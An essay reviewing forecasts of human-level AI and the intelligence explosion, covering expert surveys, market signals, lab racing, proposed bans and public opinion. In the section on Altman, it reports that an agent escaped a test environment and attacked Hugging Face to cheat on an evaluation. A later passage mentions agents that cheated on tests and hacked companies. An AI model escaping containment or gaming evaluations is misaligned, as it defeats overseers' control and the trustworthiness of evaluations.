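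The experts' dates were often fifty years apart. About a third of the experts (21 of 62) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts. Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and these followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala were not surprised, because experts judge best when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody gets such feedback about a machine that has never existed. Armstrong's *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* summarizes a later paper on five well-known cases, in which he and his co-authors again found experts overconfident and recommended models over expert judgement.

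One person made all the study's judgement calls about dates, and people who publish a date may differ from those who don't. The study is still good evidence that an expert's confident date deserves little weight if no model supports it.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular suspicion that people tend to predict wonderful technologies just in time to benefit from them. Kevin Kelly proposed this in 2007 and named it the Maes–Garreau law, partly after Pattie Maes of MIT. She had looked up everyone she could find who had publicly predicted that people would move their minds into computers. The predicted years matched the forecasters' seventieth birthdays, but nobody kept the data.

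Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions of human-level AI. Only 12 of these, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes another test, on a later version of the same data. If forecasters expected AI near the end of their lives, as the law claims, a thirty-year-old would predict a wait of about fifty years and a seventy-year-old about ten. But the correlation between age and waiting time was −0.017, practically zero.

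These results count against wishful thinking as the main influence on dates for human-level AI. They are weaker evidence about dates for the singularity. AI Impacts notes that the effect should be strongest for events that might save the forecaster's life, which human-level AI would not obviously do. Good would have been 84 at the end of the twentieth century, Vinge 86 at the end of 2030 and Kurzweil 97 in 2045. Those ages loosely fit Kelly's law, but three people are too few to test it.

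### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The best-known recent date comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI becomes a better programmer than any person in March 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought 2027 was one of the most likely years, but their medians, the dates by which they gave the event a 50% chance of happening, were somewhat later.

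Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in early 2026, after rapid progress at Anthropic, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. The group moved its dates slightly earlier again in mid-2026. In the scenario, AI makes algorithms improve one and a half times as fast in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. When METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Mowshowitz judged that actual progress was several months ahead of that schedule. His judgment depends on METR's estimate, which outsiders cannot check, that AI caused most of the acceleration.

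Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given odds on a narrower event. In *Automating AI Research*, published in May, Clark (2026) put the chance that a leading model will be able to train its own successor with no human involvement at about 60% by the end of 2028, and 30% for 2027. He cited public benchmarks as evidence. On one that asks AI to reproduce the results of published papers, for instance, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On another, small language models that AI agents had adapted to new tasks scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions made by human researchers.

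Clark thinks that most AI research is unglamorous engineering, which AI already does well. He didn't predict an earlier date because AI had not yet shown the creativity that he believes the rest requires. He said that if it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach has a fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix. Few forecasters say in advance what they will conclude if they are wrong. Clark's company stands to gain if investors believe him, but he relied on public evidence.

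A larger group expects a much broader milestone much later. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, reports a survey from April and May 2026 of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. The institute asked when most of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system with two properties:

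- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Reports usually leave out that condition. With an 80% chance of it happening this century, the date by which it has a 50% chance of happening is later than 2050. The experts also gave a 75% chance by 2065 on the same condition, and a rough calculation from that puts the date around 2057.

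Both medians fall between 21 and 24 years ahead, within the range where Armstrong and Sotala found many failed predictions. That may be a coincidence, and the panel gave a spread of dates as well as a single year.

The institute also asked experts how AI's effects by 2040 would compare with those of earlier technologies. They most often chose a level that includes electricity. They gave an 11% chance to the top level, which the institute illustrates with the rise of humans, the same comparison Vinge chose for the singularity.

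In a pilot survey with the same institute, METR (2025) asked directly about acceleration. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. When METR asked them to assume that AI could beat human researchers at month-long open-ended projects, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. METR calls the results only suggestive. The experts were a mixed group, and only one had a doctorate in computer science.

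Their answers may already look too low. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in early 2024, and the pace for Anthropic's models has nearly doubled again since October 2025. Together, those changes would be more than a threefold acceleration. But the faster pace would have to last two years, and the index is a stand-in for effective compute as METR defined it.

Expectations differ most between people who build AI and everyone else. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's staff and US adults mostly the same questions in August. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, but only 5% of US workers said the same of theirs.

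The survey covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees, according to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary. Sacher and colleagues fed the answers into an economic model. The median adult's answers implied US growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's answers implied 17.1%.

 Even the employees' figure falls short of the 20% to 30% that economists call explosive.

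Staff see models the public has not seen, which is a reason to take their views seriously. But they also chose to work at a company whose plans assume rapid progress, and many will be richer if it comes.

### Why the dates cannot be compared

These forecasts seem to disagree by decades, but much of the difference comes from the events.

| Forecast | What has to happen | What need not happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
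| *AI 2027* | AI far surpasses people at almost all intellectual work | Most businesses adopt it |
| Clark | A leading model can train its successor without people | Progress speeds up |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most of a panel agrees that AI beats top professionals at every desk job, at a limited cost | AI speeds up its own development |
| METR | Effective compute grows three times as fast for two years | AI does the research without people |
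| Sacher and colleagues | AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | AI does ordinary jobs well |

Clark's 60%, the METR experts' 20% and the panel's 2050 are compatible. Together they suggest that AI will probably soon be able to build its successor, that this will probably not triple the pace of progress, and that many professions will remain unautomated for decades. Cunningham and colleagues add that even when AI can match human researchers at the same cost, companies might keep employing people because of regulation or slow adoption.

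None of these events is an intelligence explosion, either. Clark described an explosion to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* as AI systems suddenly improving at blinding speed, which goes well beyond a model that can train its successor. A Nobel-level discovery is even less like an explosion, since AI could make such a discovery without speeding up its own development.

Small changes in wording can affect forecasts as much as the choice of event. In 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when every occupation would become fully automatable. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates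 should have been close.

The Forecasting Research Institute made a different mistake. In an early round, it asked what share of its panel would later describe AI progress as rapid, but at first it reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. It revised its report after readers objected. If every panelist were certain that a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 25%, although nobody had given rapid progress a 25% chance.

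### What AI researchers think of the argument

Grace and her colleagues also asked researchers how likely it was that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. The argument was that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. A majority rated the chance "about even" or higher, as majorities had in the group's 2016 and 2022 surveys.

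This shows that the argument was respectable among AI researchers before coding agents existed, but not that most of them expected an explosion, since the question assumed that AI already did nearly all the research and gave no date for that. The question also concerned technology in general, so someone who thought AI might find better algorithms very quickly, but would have to wait for factories and clinical trials, could reasonably have called the argument unlikely.

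### Recent forecasters have often been too slow

Good and many of his successors expected too much too soon, but recent forecasters have tended to underestimate progress, at least on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a late-2025 survey in which the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, though the set had only 15 problems, so this meant solving five.

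The same thing happened with a survey in the spring. Experts and superforecasters expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be about three and a half hours, but METR measured a little over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

It would be a mistake to move every date earlier for this reason, because benchmarks have improved faster than AI's usefulness at whole jobs, and the panel's AGI question is about jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall, so the record doesn't show which group to believe.

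### What interest rates imply

Investors have money at stake, so their expectations might be better than survey answers. In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, reveal what investors expect from AI. Expected riches should raise real rates, as in Stanford's indicator, because people have less reason to save. An expectation that AI will kill everyone should raise them for the same reason. In its simplest form, the argument is that

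real interest rate = impatience + θ × growth of consumption + yearly risk of extinction

where θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer.

Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when they wrote. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time, or markets were badly mispriced and anyone who recognized this could profit by betting that rates would rise.

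The size of the effect depends on how sure investors are. Suppose that consumption will grow by 2% a year for a decade unless AI raises the rate to 30%, that impatience adds 1%, and that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. The ten-year real rate would then be:

| Investors' chance of explosive growth | Ten-year real rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 5.1% |
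| 50% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 31.3% |

Low rates are therefore strong evidence that investors do not regard explosive growth in the next decade as nearly certain. They are much weaker evidence about whether investors see a 5% chance of it, because that would add only half a percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from other influences on interest rates. A 20% chance of extinction would raise the rate to 5.3%, almost the same as a 20% chance of explosive growth, so a rise would not show which outcome investors had in mind.

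Rates might also rise for reasons unrelated to either. Heavy government borrowing pushes them up, and so does building data centres, as Furman's simulation showed. Other effects push rates down. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, and if most of the gains go to a few owners, everyone else has no reason to spend more before those gains arrive.

The inference also assumes that investors have thought about the question and that those who are right can correct the price. A trader who expects superintelligence in 2028 earns money from higher rates only if other investors come to agree with her before then. If they don't, any profit may arrive when money matters much less, or after she has died.

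## How the belief changes what people do

Whether people believe an intelligence explosion is near affects how they invest and read the news, what companies ask of governments, which laws politicians propose and where some researchers are willing to work.

### Readings of late November

On 29 November, users of X shared a clip of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Mark (2026), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt*, quotes a post in which Schmidt calls the gains from recursive self-improvement "so shocking, I can't keep up with it" and says the process is "occurring now, this month". Mark's blog post relies on a social media post about the clip, so much of the context is missing. Earlier in the year, in a conversation that The Singju Post transcribed, Schmidt had said that recursive self-improvement was "not happening yet".

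Either AI changed a great deal between the two remarks or Schmidt began to use the term more loosely. Recursive self-improvement was well under way before either remark by Ord's inclusive definition, but there is no public sign that it has happened by Anthropic's strict one. Schmidt also has a large financial interest, which an October Fortune headline described as his "$20 billion Anthropic windfall". That doesn't make him wrong, but METR's measurements are much better evidence of acceleration than his surprise.

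Bauschard, who took the same week as the possible start of the singularity, offered more of an argument. He says his case rests on a pattern in which AI produces new knowledge and people use some of it to build better AI. His most relevant example is OpenAI's proof in October that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at most about n^2.25 steps, down from the previous record of about n^2.37. Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. Going by the exponents alone, multiplying matrices with 10,000 rows would take about a third as many steps. But exponents leave out a constant factor, which was so large in earlier record-setting methods that nobody used them in practice. The proof could therefore be a major result in mathematics and still not make any AI system faster.

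Sceptics thought less of this was new. In October the economist John Quiggin republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book because he thought the book had anticipated nearly all of the current claims. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always twenty years away. The comparison is fair to many past forecasts, but he wrote the review in 2005, so it doesn't address measurements from 2026.

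The philosopher Dan Williams took a position between these two. His *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) divides the belief into three claims: that AI will soon automate most AI research and speed it up, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each claim combines a direction with a speed, and someone can accept the direction while doubting the speed. In the November news, the proofs are evidence about direction, and METR's report is evidence about the speed of the first claim. Neither shows how quickly the rest of the world would change.

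### Altman's gentle singularity

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, still uses the word "singularity", but for something much less abrupt than Good or Vinge described. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and called the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". But he expected people in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes. Each new ability would amaze them for a while before they took it for granted. He pictured progress as one smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, which is much the same point Modis had made against Kurzweil.

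Altman's forecast that 2026 would bring systems capable of novel insights was right. His reassurance is harder to accept, because he also wrote that AI might allow a decade of research in a year, or even in a month. The latter would be 120 times the normal pace, and people might not be able to keep up even if the curve were smooth. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz accused Altman of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when the default was that it would not. Fortune (2025) reported that others accused him of hype.

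Sam Altman's later statements have been inconsistent. In July 2026 he said in a podcast interview, "We are now, like, in the singularity." A few days before the interview came out, an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Elon Musk wrote, in response to a post about this and other advances, that we are in the singularity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, also quotes Brian Jackson, an analyst who disagreed. Jackson said that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

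In December, Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Over eighteen months, he had described humanity as past the event horizon, then inside the singularity, then still waiting for it to begin. AI did not get measurably worse in that time, so these statements can't be reports of an observed threshold.

Altman's requests to governments have changed more than his vocabulary. Tom Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that Altman said he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and that there would have to be limits on how fast and how far it goes. He wanted AI to stay close enough to human intelligence that people could still make good predictions about the future. Altman treats the loss of prediction, which Vinge had described as a consequence of superhuman minds, as a reason to restrict them.

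He also said that GDP might fall even as people's lives improved, because AI would make so many things cheap. Someone who believes this will not be troubled by Furman's or Stanford's unremarkable growth figures. But official measures of real output already correct for falling prices, so lower prices alone would not hide explosive growth. The correction works less well for free or new products.

### Why companies race and ask to slow down

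Anthropic made the same two-sided case in June. It said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Anthropic expected to take part if the other leading developers did too and everyone could verify it. But it pointed out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that the chips used for them have many other uses. A developer that continued in secret might take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

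Anthropic did not offer to stop alone, saying that doing so would mainly change which company was ahead. When it loosened its safety policy earlier in the year, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026).

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the problem after a standard example in game theory. Suppose two companies each value the possible outcomes like this:

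| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

A company gets one more point by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 2 points each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. If each could check what the other was doing, and slowed only as long as the other did, each would be choosing between 3 points for slowing and 2 for racing.

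Belief in an intelligence explosion makes being ahead more valuable. A three-month lead is normally worth three months of progress, but if AI made progress ten times as fast, the same lead would be worth two and a half years at the old pace. This belief alone doesn't justify racing, though. A company also has to believe that it could keep control of the system and would use the technology better than its rivals. The 4 in the table assumes that the winner benefits from winning. Someone who thinks that nobody could control the winning system would give that outcome a very low value and would have no reason to race.

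On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, as Fortune (2026) reported. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

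Critics doubted Anthropic's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the June appeal came days after the company had reportedly filed to go public. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested that, as a test of sincerity, the company with the best model should let everyone else use it but not use it for frontier research itself. Howard thought the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, but a rival could still use the model to build a better one. His proposal would, however, stop the leader from using its own best model to get further ahead.

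The largest protest, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic sold shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that recursively self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first". The Center for AI Safety organized the statement, and its newsletter reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

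The signers hold different views on the singularity. They include Nate Soares, president of the institute where Yudkowsky works, George Hotz, who rejects a fast takeoff, and Gary Marcus, who, according to Futurism, had dismissed Anthropic's June evidence as "just faster coding". They could all object to a company that describes a danger and then speeds towards it, whether or not they believed in the danger. Anthropic's position is consistent if it would honour a joint pause. But every competitor can give the same reason for continuing, so the argument doesn't show which of them would actually stop.

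People can also pursue recursive self-improvement without fearing catastrophe. Richard Socher runs Recursive, a $4.65 billion startup trying to build self-improving AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself* that Socher dismisses accounts of catastrophe as "very creative sci-fi scenarios".

### From open letters to bills

Campaigners have asked for stronger measures than the companies have. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, called for a pause in large AI experiments. No pause followed (Future of Life Institute, *Statement*, 2026). In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatures.

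In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a similar proposal in the US Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

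The narrower ban would depend heavily on how it defined recursive self-improvement. If the definition included any AI that helps to build AI, every leading developer would break the law whenever an engineer used a coding agent. If it included only AI that builds its successor without human help, a company could comply by having one person approve each step. A workable law would need something regulators can measure, such as the time between AI generations or how much of the research continues without human approval. Amodei's proposed speed limits come closer to this, but they would still require inspectors with access to the companies.

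### Acting early or adapting

The two expectations lead to different policies because they imply different amounts of warning. Suppose a legislature needs eighteen months to respond to a new danger. If the pace of progress had already doubled and kept accelerating until each step took three months, as in the earlier example with a minimum training time, AI would make what used to be five years of progress before the law took effect, rather than eighteen months. People who expect this want the rules and the means of enforcing them in place beforehand.

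Those who expect bounded progress usually prefer to adapt as the effects appear. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, want institutions that can withstand many kinds of trouble, because nobody can foresee which will come. Waiting lets regulators see which harms are real, so they are less likely to write rules for a technology that never arrives, delay useful products or protect the largest companies from competition.

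Slow institutions seem reassuring only if AI has to act through them. Anthropic accepts that even a self-improving AI could not hold elections sooner than a constitution allows. But if an AI could bypass institutions, for instance by breaking into computers, their slowness would delay any response to it.

A simple calculation shows how probabilities and costs combine. Let p be the chance of an explosion, L the loss from being unprepared for one, and C the cost of precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. Acting early is worthwhile if

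p × L > (1 − p) × C

If L is nine times C, precautions are worthwhile at any p above 10%, so Kokotajlo (above 50%) and Erdil (about 20%) would both take them. Patel reports that they agree a serious plan is needed in either case, and favour less hostility towards China if a global treaty may be necessary. If L were only equal to C, the threshold would be 50%, and the two might choose differently.

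The formula doesn't account for the chance that the precautions would fail. A ban that only one country obeyed could have all of the drawbacks and little of the benefit. If L is large enough, the formula justifies almost any restriction at almost any probability, so people who use this argument need evidence about the size of the loss as well as its likelihood.

Some measures make sense without settling the probability:

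| Measure | Value if an explosion is near | Value if progress is bounded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent measurement of how much AI speeds up AI research | Gives warning while people can still act | Shows that drastic limits are unnecessary |
| Mandatory reports of safety incidents | Reveal loss of control early | Reveal ordinary faults that developers can fix |
| Faster repair of software | Leaves AI fewer computers to break into | Protects against criminals who use AI |
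| Methods for verifying a pause | Make a joint pause possible | Could help to enforce other AI agreements |

Software repair is already urgent and would remain so even if AI never improved again. Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, its effort to secure important software, and that people now find flaws faster than they can fix them.

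US states have begun to require some of the other measures. From January 2027, New York will make large developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The reasoning of the laws' sponsors does not depend on a singularity. In New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), they described as a "warning shot" the summer's incidents, in which AI agents cheated on tests and hacked companies.

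### Careers, savings and study

The clearest personal effects are among people who work on AI. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and urged his colleagues to reconsider their jobs. He wrote that the companies were racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Pachocki has stayed at OpenAI, although he too calls a race to recursive self-improvement risky. Fortune (2026) reports that he and executives at both companies hope more powerful models will help make later ones safe. Coxon and Pachocki seem to disagree more about whether people inside the companies can make such AI safer than about whether it is coming.

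In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, Hotz (2026) writes that he used to believe in a fast takeoff after reading Yudkowsky, but changed his mind when his company, comma, had to ship a device about as complicated as a phone. Parts arrived late or failed, a chip took three months to make, and smarter people would not have sped up shipping from China. His experience is good evidence about hardware, but weaker evidence about software research, where the present acceleration is happening.

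These are individual cases, and people who resign in public or write about losing their faith are not typical. There is even less evidence about how the belief affects ordinary people's savings and studies. It is not even clear whether the belief leads people to save less, because they hope to become rich, or more, because they fear losing their jobs.

Deciding whether to train for a career poses a similar problem. Suppose a student is considering six years of training for a desk job and thinks there is an even chance that AI will do the job better by the time she finishes. The training might still be worth it if it led to other work, or if employers adopted AI slowly. If she skipped it and AI stalled, she could lose decades of higher earnings. She therefore needs to consider how quickly employers would respond to AI, as well as what it will be able to do.

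Some changes in how people work don't depend on beliefs about the future. Altman points to startups in which two or three founders direct a large number of AI agents. Today's tools are reason enough to organize a company that way, whether or not the founders expect a singularity.

### Faith and marketing

Critics have long said that the singularity is a religious idea in technical language. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made this case most carefully in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He found that both express alienation from the present world and promise that a perfect one will soon replace it, where the saved will live in new bodies. In the modern version, the new body is a machine that runs a copy of the mind. Geraci also argued that these promises helped win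 funding and prestige for robotics and AI research.

The comparison fits Kurzweil, whose definition centres on the merger of people and machines, but it fits Good's argument less well, because the steps from a machine that designs machines to an intelligence explosion involve no paradise or new bodies.

In *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, Robbins (2026) compares the present to England in 1009, when King Æthelred responded to a Viking army by ordering three days of prayer and fasting. Five years later, the Archbishop of York preached that the world was nearing its end. Robbins thinks today's elites are similarly absorbed in visions of doom while most people have more pressing problems. But his example also shows that apocalyptic language can exaggerate a danger that still needs a practical response, since the Vikings were a real threat even though the archbishop was wrong about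 the end of the world.

Others suspect that such claims are more salesmanship than belief. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) described many of Altman's statements as sounding like "hustles" or "pitches". AI companies benefit if investors think the first company to build self-improving AI will win everything. They can also benefit from fear of AI, if it leads to rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

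Neither charge shows that the belief is false. People can believe something true because it comforts them, or repeat it because it makes them money. Williams adds that many well-informed people hold the belief, including AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records, so fraud is a poor explanation for it. The marketing theory is also hard to reconcile with METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much its progress had accelerated. A company that wanted only to impress investors would have overstated it, although the lower figure also kept Anthropic below a threshold in its own safety policy.

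The charges do help to explain some things that the evidence about AI cannot, such as why the word has survived so many changes of meaning, why promises of immortality accompany claims about research productivity, and why executives announce a singularity that nobody has defined. They are good reasons to ignore such announcements and look at the measurements instead. Critics have interests as well, since Hotz and some other signatories of the statement against Anthropic run AI companies.

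### What the public thinks

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said it was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compares five surveys and reaches the conclusion in its title. It also cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

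These answers do not mean that most Americans expect an intelligence explosion. Someone who thinks the chance is 2% could answer "somewhat concerned", and a person may say AI is moving too fast because of jobs, schools or electricity bills. Far more US adults worry about survival than expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Wanting slower progress also does not mean that people support any particular law, since few respondents would have had the details or drawbacks of a ban in mind.

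Schmidt has blamed the AI industry's unpopularity on its failure to advertise the benefits. TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem* suggests that people may understand the technology well enough and dislike what it does. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. An international agreement to slow AI down would need support from governments in both groups.
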